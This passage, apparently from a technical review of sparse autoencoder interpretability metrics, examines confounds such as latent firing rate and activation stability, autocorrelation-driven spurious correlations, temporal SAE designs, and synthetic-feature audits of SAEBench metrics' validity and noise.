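Matching can also hide a real effect by changing which latents remain in the comparison. In an earlier design, Jedryszek and Crook matched stable and unstable latents on firing rate and found no difference in interpretability. Most of the matched latents fired often, and almost none in that range were clearly interpretable, so the comparison could show little difference. Among latents that fired less often, 9 of 17 stable ones passed the intruder test, compared with 8 of 124 unstable ones. Jedryszek and Crook chose this range knowing that stability predicted interpretability there, so the gap may be exaggerated. Showing the comparison across the full range of firing rates would avoid both problems.

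### What adjustment can't fix

A partial correlation removes a confound only to the extent that the researcher has measured it accurately. In the example with the 1,000 latents, if the developers estimate firing rates from a short text, only 70% of the variation in their estimates might reflect real differences. The correlations of 0.75 and 0.78 would then shrink by a factor of √0.7, to about 0.63 and 0.65, and the partial correlation would be about 0.32 instead of 0.04. With 1,000 latents, this is far larger than chance would produce, so the developers would wrongly conclude that their score adds information. Firing rates are easy to measure, so the developers can fix this by using much more text.

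Noise in the score can hide a confound. When van der Ben and colleagues drew fresh example passages, four autointerp scores had a reliability of at most 0.35 on both models, where 1 is ideal. If the errors are random, a score with a reliability of 0.35 can't be expected to correlate above √0.35, or about 0.59, with any fixed property of the latents. A weak correlation with firing rate may therefore only mean that the score is noisy. Averaging the score over ten independent draws would raise a reliability of 0.35 to about 0.84.

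Even with perfect measurement, a partial correlation near zero would not show what causes what. We would expect it if a high firing rate makes latents easier to rate and to score, whatever they mean. We would also expect it if meaningful latents fire more often and the score detects meaning only through the firing rate. In that case, adjusting for firing rate would remove the signal that the score was built to detect.

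The same danger exists with activation size in CLIP. Dreyer and colleagues approximate a latent's effect on the output as its activation multiplied by the gradient, so for a given gradient, a larger activation means a larger effect. Removing everything that correlates with size could therefore remove part of what makes a latent important. Size alone is still not a substitute for importance, since the output fell more slowly when they deleted latents in order of activation size than when they also took the gradient into account.

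A researcher can separate these possibilities for firing rate by changing the rate while keeping the latent the same. For example, they could score a cooking latent on two collections of text, one with few recipes and one with many, using the same description and the same kinds of passages. The latent fires more often in the second collection. If its score is also higher there, the score depends on the firing rate itself.

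## Scores that correlate with the stability of activation traces

Stability over time causes more problems than activation size or firing rate. Like them, it can affect both a score and the property the score is meant to measure, but it also makes unrelated traces correlate by chance far more than the usual significance tests allow for. The hypothetical metric M is vulnerable to both problems because the only evidence for it is a correlation of 0.8 with stability.

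### Three definitions of stability

"Trace stability" has no standard definition. There are three obvious candidates:

- Lag-1 autocorrelation is the r that M's makers used, which compares each activation with the next.
- Windowed variance is the variance of the activations within a short stretch of text. Low variance counts as stable.
- The smoothness score comes from work on Temporal SAEs by Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. It looks for the largest jump between neighbouring tokens.

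For a latent i that fires at least once in a passage, the smoothness score is

S_i = max over t of |f_i(t) − f_i(t−1)| / ‖x_t − x_{t−1}‖

Here f_i(t) is the latent's activation on token t, and x_t is the model's full activation vector, or hidden state, on that token. Dividing by the change in the hidden state avoids penalising a latent for changing sharply when the hidden state does too. Bhalla and colleagues average S_i over the latents that fired and then over passages. A lower score means a smoother latent.

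The three definitions can rank the same latents in three different orders. Take three short traces, and assume that the hidden state moves a distance of 10 at every token:

| Trace | Autocorrelation | Variance | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic latent: 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.63 | 6.25 | 0.50 |
| Single-word latent: 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.16 | 3.94 | 0.60 |
| Nearly constant latent: 5.0, 5.1, 5.0, 5.1, 5.0, 5.1, 5.0, 5.1 | −0.88 | 0.0025 | 0.01 |

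The topic latent is the most stable by autocorrelation and the least stable by variance. The nearly constant latent looks ideal on the other two measures, although it carries almost no information about the text. A paper that reports a link with "stability" therefore has to specify which measure it used.

The smoothness score also depends on scale, so it fails the rescaling test. Halving a latent's activations and doubling its decoder direction halves the score, while the variance falls to a quarter and the autocorrelation stays the same. Two SAEs that encode the same information with activations of different sizes can therefore get different smoothness scores. Because the score uses the largest jump, longer passages tend to score worse, so comparisons need passages of equal length.

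### Why stability is cheap

Text is often repetitive. A page about whales mentions whales many times, so a network that reads it will have similar activations from one token to the next, whether or not it has learned anything about whales.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) projected a language model's activation on one token onto the space spanned by its activations on the preceding tokens, to measure how much the earlier activations explain. With 500 tokens of context, they explained up to 80% of the variance. By chance, 500 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would capture about 22% of a random vector.

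They also found that the activations are non-stationary, meaning that their statistics change with position in the text. Autocorrelation differed between early and late positions, and describing the activations took more dimensions as the text went on. So two unrelated latents can correlate if both tend to become more active later in a passage.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, trace some of this stability to the tokens themselves. They define a layer's autocorrelation at lag τ as the average dot product between its standardised activations at two positions τ tokens apart. Before the first layer, this essentially measures how often the same token recurs at that distance, beyond what token frequencies alone would produce. Replacing the token embeddings with random vectors hardly changes the shape of the autocorrelation curve. An untrained transformer adds further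 stability. In their experiment on synthetic data, its activations were correlated equally at every lag because its attention heads averaged almost evenly over all preceding tokens, and positions that average over mostly the same tokens have similar activations.

Training changes the pattern. In five pretrained models, autocorrelation grew with depth, and so did the number of consecutive tokens for which a typical SAE latent stayed on. A latent that fires often will have longer runs by chance, so Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens' positions within each sequence, which preserves every firing rate but destroys the order. Most of the growth in run length disappeared, so firing rate doesn't explain most of it. A benchmark metric that rises with stability will therefore tend to favour later layers, and comparisons between latents from different layers need to account for this.

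### SAEs that are smooth by design

Bhalla and colleagues built Temporal SAEs because they suspected that ordinary SAEs find too many latents for single words and punctuation. They reserve 20% of the latents as "high-level" and add a loss that makes these latents agree on neighbouring tokens. With z_t for the vector of high-level latents on token t, s for cosine similarity and i and j for passages in a batch of N, the main term is

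−(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp s(z_t⁽ⁱ⁾, z_{t−1}⁽ⁱ⁾) / Σ_j exp s(z_t⁽ⁱ⁾, z_{t−1}⁽ʲ⁾) ]

The loss is low when a token's high-level latents resemble those of the previous token in the same passage and differ from those in other passages. Latents that never changed would satisfy the first condition perfectly but fail the second, whereas the smoothness score does not penalize them.

On Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs scored as follows (BatchTopK is a standard design that keeps only the largest activations in each batch):

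| | Smoothness, all latents | High-level | Low-level | Autointerp score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.13 | – | – | 0.83 |

The Temporal SAE's high-level latents are smoother, but its training objective rewards smoothness in those latents, so their low score mainly confirms that the training worked. Over all latents, the Temporal SAE is no smoother than the BatchTopK SAE, and the two have identical autointerp scores.

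The smoothness result may not be robust either. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained their own Temporal SAEs in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. They got the same two scores as Bhalla and colleagues on Gemma, but the opposite order on a small Pythia model. On Pythia, their high-level latents scored 0.18 and their low-level latents 0.11, compared with the 0.09 and 0.17 that Bhalla and colleagues reported. The cause is unclear, but because the score depends on scale, a different division of activation size between the two groups could be enough to reverse the order.

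Luo and colleagues' own design doesn't decide in advance which latents should be slow. Each latent j has a token-by-token activation a_j and a state h_j, which the decoder uses to rebuild the activation vector:

h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t)

λ_j is learned during training and lies between 0 and 1. The state follows the current token when λ_j is near 0 and averages over many earlier tokens when λ_j is near 1. Any such average is stable, even if the input is pure noise: with λ_j = 0.9, the state then has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9.

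They checked how much of the smoothness comes from this averaging by scoring both the state and the activation that feeds it. "Slow" means the 1% of latents with the highest λ, and "fast" the lowest 50%:

| | Pythia | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Slow latents, state | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Slow latents, activation | 0.206 | 0.263 |
| Fast latents, state | 0.195 | 0.175 |
| Fast latents, activation | 0.215 | 0.202 |

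Before averaging, the slow latents are less smooth than those of the other SAEs, which score 0.13 to 0.15. The slow latents' smoothness therefore comes from the averaging. Scoring the signal before the average as well is a useful check for any method that reports smooth features and contains a moving average.

### How unrelated traces come to correlate

A researcher might correlate a latent's trace with a label, such as whether each token belongs to a passage about medicine. If the trace is stable, its value usually changes little from one token to the next, so each new token adds little information. An ordinary significance test still treats 1,000 tokens as 1,000 independent observations.

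Take two unrelated series whose autocorrelations shrink by factors of a and b with each further token. The variance of the correlation measured between them is approximately

(1/n)(1 + 2ab + 2(ab)² + …) = (1/n) × (1 + ab)/(1 − ab)

This equals the variance for independent observations if we replace n with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

With a = b = 0.95 and n = 1,000, the effective sample size is 1,000 × 0.0975/1.9025, or about 51. If the tokens were independent, a correlation of 0.25 would be 7.9 standard errors from zero. With 51 effective observations, the standard error is 0.14 rather than 0.03, so the same correlation is only 1.8 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

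Searching many latents makes this worse. With 51 effective observations, the best of 16,000 meaningless latents would reach a correlation of roughly 0.56 with the label, instead of 0.13.

The correction depends on the product ab, so it disappears if either series has no autocorrelation. Comparing a stable latent with a label that changes at random from token to token therefore needs no correction. But topic, language and speaker, the labels researchers most often want to match with stable latents, are also stable.

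George Udny Yule described this problem in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). Between 1866 and 1911, the share of English marriages held in the Church of England had a correlation of 0.95 with the death rate, because both fell. The formula for n_eff doesn't cover such trends, since it assumes that each series keeps returning to a fixed average. If two series wander without returning to a fixed average, collecting more data may not bring their correlation closer to zero.

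Neuroscientists met the same problem in recordings of brain cells. *Striatal Action-Value Neurons Reconsidered* (Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein, 2018) examined claims that certain neurons track how valuable an animal considers an action. That value changes slowly as the animal learns, and firing rates also drift slowly. The standard analysis falsely identified such neurons even in recordings from the motor and auditory cortex of animals that were not doing the task.

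In *Nonsense Correlations in Neuroscience* (2020), Kenneth Harris compared several remedies on simulated signals that drift, and two worked best. If the experimenter generated one of the signals at random, they can generate many more the same way and check how often those correlate just as strongly with the other signal. If there are many recording sessions, they can pair the neural data from one session with the behaviour from another. Both methods are easier to use with language models than with animals, because a researcher can run the model on as many new texts as they like.

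### Do a model's words describe its activations?

*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) studies models' self-descriptions, with autocorrelation as its central measurement. Dadfar asked Llama 3.1 70B to write up to 1,000 numbered observations, called "pulls", of what happens when it processes the question "what are you?", and let it invent its own vocabulary. For each run, Dadfar counted words such as "loop", "recursive" and "circular", and measured the lag-1 autocorrelation of activation size in an early layer.

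Over 50 runs, the two correlated at 0.44. In 25 runs in which the model wrote about things that involve loops, such as roller coasters and knitting, the correlation was only 0.05, although the words occurred about nine times as often. Dadfar concludes that the words track the model's internal state only when the model examines itself.

The design avoids the effective sample size problem because each run counts as one observation and the runs are independent. The control with ordinary descriptions was also a good idea, and it ruled out one claim. "Surge" and similar words correlated at 0.44 with the largest activation in the self-examination runs, but at 0.60 in the descriptive runs, so Dadfar doesn't treat that link as specific to self-examination.

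The control for "loop" is weaker than it looks. With 25 runs, the 95% confidence interval around 0.05 extends from about −0.35 to 0.44, so it only just excludes a correlation as strong as the original. A direct test of the difference between 0.44 and 0.05 gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the data don't clearly establish that the two correlations differ, even though only the first is significant.

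Length could also explain the correlations. Longer runs contain more of every word, and Dadfar used raw counts without adjusting for length, arguing that deeper self-examination produces both more text and more of these words. But the word "pull", which labels the numbered steps, correlated with autocorrelation at 0.40, almost as strongly as "loop" did. Across ten ordinary control words and five measures of activation, 16 of 50 tests were nominally significant, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. Most of the 16 involved the power of slow oscillations, which correlated at 0.65 with the word "the". Dividing word counts by the number of tokens removed that artefact. It also removed one apparent finding in a second model, Qwen 2.5 32B, where a correlation fell from 0.45 to −0.04. Others remained, including one between "mirror" words and slow oscillations, which went from 0.62 to 0.60.

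Dadfar argues that length can't explain the result for "loop", because the descriptive runs were even longer and showed no correlation. However, length can produce a correlation only if it varies between runs. If the descriptive runs were all about equally long, length could produce a correlation in the self-examination runs and none in the descriptive ones. Reporting the correlation with length held constant would help to settle this.

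Repetition in the text could also produce the correlation. A run that falls into a repetitive format will probably repeat words such as "loop" and have more regular activations, even without any introspection. To test this, a researcher could feed the finished transcripts to a different model and measure its activations. If "loop" words correlate with autocorrelation in that model too, the text is enough to explain the link.

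Dadfar also proposes testing whether, within a run, autocorrelation is higher in the stretches where "loop" appears, but nobody has yet reported this test. It would remove differences between runs but reintroduce the problem of dependent tokens, so it would need the shifts or surrogates described next.

### Testing metric M

The following tests run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding. M's results are invented, like M.

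The first check is to test stability as a metric alongside M. Suppose M's developers label 200 documents by topic and language, and measure how accurately each of their thousand latents detects one of the labels. M correlates with this accuracy at 0.50, but stability alone, r, correlates with it at 0.60, and M's partial correlation with accuracy, controlling for r, is about 0.04.

A circular shift moves a trace some number of tokens along the text and puts the part that runs off the end back at the beginning. The trace keeps its values, its firing rate and, except at the join, its autocorrelation, but no longer lines up with the text. To test whether a latent tracks French, a researcher compares the correlation between its original trace and the French passages with the correlations from a few hundred random shifts. The text needs many separate French passages, because otherwise few of the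 shifts will be really different. If the trace drifts over the text, the join creates an artificial jump and the test can give false positives.

M is computed only from a latent's activations, so shifting the trace by 5,000 tokens barely changes the score. But the shift lines up a French latent's activations with whatever text comes 5,000 tokens later, and no description of the latent is then true. M therefore doesn't measure whether a latent's activity matches anything in the text. At best, it identifies the kind of trace that meaningful latents often have.

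Surrogate traces with the same spectrum as the real ones show which properties of a trace affect M. To make one, the researcher uses a Fourier transform to split a trace into waves of different frequencies, keeps the strength of each wave, randomises its starting point and adds the waves back together. The surrogate has the same autocorrelation as the original at every lag (treating the trace as circular) but is otherwise scrambled. This simple version is unsuitable for SAE latents, because their activations are mostly zero and never negative, while the surrogates look like smooth noise around an average. An iterated version, which alternately restores the spectrum and the original set of values, resembles the real traces much more closely. If M ranks the thousand latents almost the same way on these surrogates as on the real traces, it depends on little beyond autocorrelation and the distribution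 of values.

A drop in M on the surrogates isn't yet evidence that M tracks meaning. The surrogates are stationary, but Lubana and colleagues compared real activations with a stationary surrogate and found that real activations are not stationary. M might only be detecting that activations change with position.

Luo and colleagues built a control text that breaks up topics but keeps sentences whole. They joined sentences from different documents, never placing two from the same document next to each other. They measured how long the signal along a latent's direction stays raised after the latent fires. The signal fell with distance τ, in tokens, roughly as τ^−0.32 in natural text and τ^−0.9 in shuffled text. On these curves, the signal at 64 tokens is 26% of its value at one token in natural text, and about 2% in shuffled text. Much of the long-range stability in ordinary SAE latents therefore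 comes from documents staying on one topic.

The shuffle test for M should use a latent whose meaning doesn't depend on the wider document. A French latent, for example, should still fire on French sentences after the shuffle, so a measure of its meaning should hardly change. If M drops sharply, it was responding to the length of the French passages. Lag-1 autocorrelation is too insensitive to the shuffle to be a useful comparison. With 20-token sentences, it falls only from nearly 1 to about 0.95, because most neighbouring tokens remain neighbours. Autocorrelation at a lag of 20 falls to about zero.

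The unit of analysis should then be the whole document rather than the token. The correlation of 0.8 comes from a single text, so it is unknown how much it would vary with another. Using a thousand latents doesn't make up for this, because latents that respond to the same passages switch on and off together. To estimate the variation, researchers could repeatedly draw 200 documents at random with replacement from the 200 available, recompute M and r for every latent, and see how much the correlation changes. It may well stay near 0.8, which would establish that M is reliably linked to stability, but not whether it is linked to meaning.

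The most informative test would vary meaning while holding smoothness fixed. M's developers could generate random numbers, smooth them with Luo and colleagues' formula until their autocorrelation matches that of a real latent, and set the lowest values to zero so that the firing rates also match. These decoys would have no meaning by construction. Random directions in the network would be worse decoys, because averaging their activations over a passage could pick up its topic. If the decoys get the same M as the real latents, M is measuring smoothness.

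Bhalla and colleagues have already run an experiment of this kind on the smoothness score, though for another purpose. In one variant of their SAE for Pythia, the loss compared each token with a random earlier token instead of the previous one. The smoothness of the high-level latents didn't change, although what they represented changed considerably. Simple classifiers trained on five latents became 11 points better at identifying which question a token came from and 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech.

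### Might stable features really be more meaningful?

One could defend M by arguing that stability isn't a confound, because abstract features last longer than superficial ones. Cagnetta and Acevedo found evidence for this in a small transformer trained on artificial sentences of 32 tokens, each generated from a tree of hidden variables. Variables higher in the tree govern more tokens. In the layer they examined most closely, the persistence of known variables accounted for 55% to 95% of the measured autocorrelation. During training, each new plateau in the autocorrelation appeared just as the model learned the corresponding level of the tree.

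Stable latents are also useful in ordinary language models. The Temporal SAE's latents were better than those of other SAEs at identifying the subject of an exam question, and its high-level latents were better for steering a model towards a concept while keeping its text coherent. Luo and colleagues ranked their latents by λ without using labels. A small set of the slowest latents predicted the current subject nearly as well as a set chosen using the subject labels. When an agent's input contained a hidden malicious instruction, slow latents also retained evidence of it for longer than the other representations did.

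But most of these experiments use targets that are themselves stable. The subject of a question is the same on every token of the question, so a slow latent has an advantage in predicting it. Steering usually raises a latent over an entire text, which, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, suits latents trained to stay on. When the target changes quickly, the advantage can disappear or reverse. In Luo and colleagues' autointerp test, fast latents scored 0.93 on Pythia and slow ones 0.84. On Gemma the scores were 0.89 and 0.79. That test used the slow latents' activations before averaging, so it may undervalue them, but the high-scoring fast latents were not noise and included precise detectors for patent numbers and database commands.

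Stability is therefore reasonable evidence that a latent carries context, such as the topic or the language, but poor evidence about whether it is meaningful in general. The "blue" neuron, for example, has a clear meaning but an r near 0. To remain defensible, the argument for M should be limited to the claim that M finds latents for lasting properties of a text, and M should be tested against r on that task. The test should also include labels that change from word to word, such as whether a verb is negated, because a metric of meaning should still work on them and a metric of persistence should fail.

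## Testing the metric itself against known features, noise and training

The decoy traces proposed for M are meaningless by construction. A metric that scores whole SAEs also needs the opposite test, on activations built from known features. Researchers can then work out how good each SAE is and check whether the metric's scores match.

### Activations from a known dictionary

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate such activations without a language model. Their dictionary has 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space, and each direction stands for one feature. They build an activation vector in four steps:

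1. Choose which features fire. Firing rates run from 40% of samples for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest, and weak random correlations make some features tend to fire together.
2. Give each firing feature a magnitude, drawn from a bell curve with a mean between 4 and 5. Negative values become zero.
3. Apply the hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees with four branches at each split. A feature can fire only if its parent does, and two children of the same parent can't fire together. If the parent were "animal", for example, "dog" could fire only with "animal" and never with "bird".
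4. Add up the directions: a = Σ c_i d_i + b, where d_i is the direction of feature i, c_i is its magnitude (0 if it doesn't fire) and b is a constant vector.

On average, 34 features fire at once. The feature directions outnumber the dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other, and the average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is 0.15. The SAE receives only the finished vectors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect language models to have more features than any SAE has latents. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU.

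### Two scores for the truth

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which despite its name is computed from cosine similarities, measures whether an SAE has found the right directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature, chooses the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and takes the average:

MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) Σ |w_j · d_i|

L is the number of latents, N is the number of features, w_j is the direction of latent j, and the sum runs over the matched pairs. Take three latents and three features with these similarities:

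| | "animal" | "dog" | "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Latent 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Latent 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Matching latent 1 to "dog" and latent 2 to "animal" gives the highest possible total, 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.0, so the MCC is 2.0/3 = 0.67. Matching each latent in turn to the best remaining feature would give only 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.7.

Firing F1 measures whether latents fire on the samples that contain their features. It compares each latent with the feature closest to it in direction, and several latents may share a feature. Here latents 1 and 2 both count as "animal" latents, and none counts as a "dog" latent. Suppose latent 1 fires on 100 samples, 80 of which contain "animal", and "animal" occurs in 160 samples. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 = 0.62. The SAE's score is the average F1 over its latents.

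An SAE can do well on one score and badly on the other. Three identical copies of a perfect "animal" latent would have an F1 of 1 but an MCC of only 1/3 if the features are at right angles. An SAE with perfect directions whose latents fire too readily would still have an MCC of 1 but a lower F1.

### Explaining the variance without finding the features

Korznikov and colleagues used a smaller synthetic dictionary to test whether an SAE that reconstructs well has found the features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and firing rates that varied by a factor of about 20,000. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

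All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but they recovered very different shares of the features. TopK recovered 43%, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings in this setup, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while recovering almost no rare features.

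When every feature fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, though they still explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents per sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

An SAE's reconstruction can even improve while its recovery of the true features gets worse. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, these SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly on both truth scores. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions raised their explained variance further and lowered their truth scores. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations poorly but had the best truth scores. Their F1 still peaked at about 0.88,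 compared with 0.974 for ordinary probes trained on the correct labels.

### An audit of SAEBench

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, published in May 2026, David Chanin uses these synthetic features to audit SAEBench. The audit sets five requirements for a metric:

1. It rises with the SAE's true quality.
2. It rises as the SAE trains.
3. It gives the same SAE nearly the same score on every run.
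4. It separates SAEs by much more than its own fluctuations.
5. It ranks SAEs the same way under settings that should be interchangeable.

No single group of SAEs can test all five. Chanin therefore uses synthetic SAEs for the first requirement, repeated runs on one fixed SAE for the third, and checkpoints saved during training for the rest. The audit covers six metrics:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier to detect a concept from only the k most informative latents.
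- The sae-probes version does the same on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues instead of five, and tunes each classifier by cross-validation.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a classifier for, say, profession on data in which every doctor is male, deletes the N latents most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) deletes the N latents that matter most to a classifier for one profession and measures how much more that classifier suffers than those for other professions.
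- Autointerp and RAVEL are the tests described earlier, of written descriptions and of edits to single facts.

### Which metrics follow the truth

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity each. He also built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A probing task might test whether feature 1,347 is firing. Other tasks combine several features, because a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to "capital L or lowercase L" inside a model.

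The audit includes two useful controls. One is an oracle SAE whose latents are exactly the 4,096 most frequent features, so both its truth scores are 1. The other is a set of tasks about the 12,288 rarer features, which an SAE with 4,096 latents presumably doesn't track, so a metric shouldn't reward SAEs on those tasks.

The table shows the rank correlation of each metric with MCC across the 35 SAEs. The settings are 1, 4 and 16 latents for probing, and 10, 100 and 500 deleted latents for TPP and SCR.

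| | Low setting | Middle setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one frequent feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, frequent and rare features combined | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Probing, one rare feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, frequent features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, frequent features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

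Sparse probing did best. Its scores track the ground truth on the features an SAE should have learned and are mostly unaffected by the others. But the scores saturate. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single frequent features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing can therefore identify a bad SAE but can hardly distinguish between good ones.

TPP had no relationship with MCC at its standard setting of ten latents, and it tracked the ground truth better on rare features than on frequent ones. Chanin suspects that TPP detects some mixing of rare and frequent features within the latents.

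At its standard setting of ten deletions, SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with SAE quality, but it ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 deletions, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. One possible reason is that each spurious attribute in these tasks consists of one or two features. A perfect SAE represents those with one or two latents, so the remaining deletions can only remove other information, perhaps including some that the classifier needs.

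Chanin also reports that SCR's correlation at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variations in which the synthetic features fired more often or varied more in magnitude. Each variation had only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation from five has a standard error of about 0.5 when there is no real relationship. This is therefore much weaker evidence than the result for 500 deletions.

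### Metrics that ignore the decoder

Chanin also ran the shuffled-decoder control on a real SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Each latent kept its firing pattern but got another latent's decoder direction. A second control had random weights and the same sparsity as the original SAE.

| | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
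| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

The first three metrics don't use the decoder, so damaging it doesn't change their scores. They are fine for claims about when latents fire but can't support a claim that a latent's direction represents a concept. This makes the advice to avoid TPP and SCR awkward to follow, because only TPP, SCR and RAVEL were affected by the damage, and SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only on Gemma 2 2B. A benchmark builder who drops TPP and SCR therefore needs another test of directions, such as steering.

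### What synthetic features can't test

The synthetic tests assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. If a language model represents some concepts as curved surfaces or in several dimensions, a metric could pass every synthetic test and still score SAEs on that model incorrectly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test, since an SAE that fails when its basic assumption holds is unlikely to work on a real model. This is persuasive as long as the synthetic problem is no harder than the real one in other ways. Nobody can check that because, as they acknowledge, we don't know how many features a language model has, how strongly those correlate or how much their directions overlap. They estimate that the overlap in SynthSAEBench is well above what trillions of features would produce in a large modern model. In the dictionary of Korznikov and colleagues,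 the typical cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. The exact share of features recovered therefore shouldn't be applied to language models. The conclusion that an SAE can explain variance without finding features doesn't depend on that share.

Some evidence suggests that the synthetic results are realistic. On real models, as on the synthetic benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs beat their rivals despite worse reconstruction, and supervised probes beat SAEs. But these patterns were already known when the benchmark appeared, so a new prediction that later held on a language model would be stronger evidence.

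Autointerp can't be tested this way, because feature 1,347 has no text for a language model to describe. RAVEL can't either, because it needs a real language model whose answers it can change. A partial substitute for testing autointerp would be to write a rule, such as "fires on the names of months", and compute its activations on ordinary text. The correct description should then score higher than near misses such as "fires on dates".

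### How far apart two scores must be

A metric that tracks ground truth on average may still be too noisy to compare two SAEs. Chanin ran each SAEBench metric five times with different random seeds on the same SAE, so any variation in the scores came from the metric.

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between two single scores then has a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ², and a standard deviation of σ√2. If we knew σ exactly, a gap of 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard deviations would be significant at the 5% level. But five runs give only an estimate, s, so the factor of 1.96 has to be replaced by 2.78, the value from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

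smallest reliable gap = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For SCR with 500 deletions, s is 0.022, so two SAEs must differ by at least 0.086. The same calculation for other metrics gives:

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Autointerp, 1,000 latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
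| SCR, 10 deletions | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 deletions | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 deletions | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

At TPP's standard setting, the gap needed to distinguish two SAEs is larger than the average score. Averaging several runs per SAE reduces this gap. The audit's formula gives a threshold of about 2.3s for three runs each and 1.5s for five, although the audit's text says 1.6s and 1.0s. The noise varied by up to a factor of about two between SAEs, so a careful comparison should measure s on the SAEs being compared.

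Passing this threshold shows that two particular SAEs differ on the metric, but not that one design is better, because the same design trained from another seed might also have scored differently.

### Scores during training

Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly as they trained to measure that second source of noise. The first group had four very different SAEs, each trained on 1.5 billion tokens.

TPP with 50 or more deletions fell during training for all four SAEs, making them look worse the longer they trained. At 500 deletions, it fell by 0.026 to 0.062 per billion tokens. At the standard setting of ten, it rose slightly. SCR fell for all four SAEs with 50 or more deletions, and for two of them even at its standard setting. Nobody knows the true quality of these SAEs, and some kinds of quality might decline late in training. But probing, autointerp and reconstruction all improved over the same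 period, as did TPP at low settings, so the declines more likely come from the metric than from the SAEs.

Chanin also compared the spread between the four SAEs with the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. The spread was 14 times as large as the fluctuation for squared reconstruction error, 5 to 7 times for sae-probes and only 1.8 times for autointerp. Reconstruction error is thus by far the steadiest of these measures, but the synthetic experiments show that it can still measure the wrong thing.

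The second group is closer to what researchers usually compare. It had four variants of the Matryoshka design that differed in one training setting, with three training seeds each. The choice of variant accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only 7 of 34 scores, a level that noise would almost never reach. Four of the seven were reconstruction measures, and the others were RAVEL and two versions of sae-probes. On nine scores, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, a different variant came first for each of the three seeds. That would happen 38% of the time if the winners were chosen at random.

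The average correlation between the metrics' rankings also fell, from 0.44 on the four very different SAEs to 0.08 on the four similar ones. SAEBench can therefore separate SAEs that differ greatly, but noise will usually hide a small improvement to a design.

### Autointerp scores and the pipeline behind them

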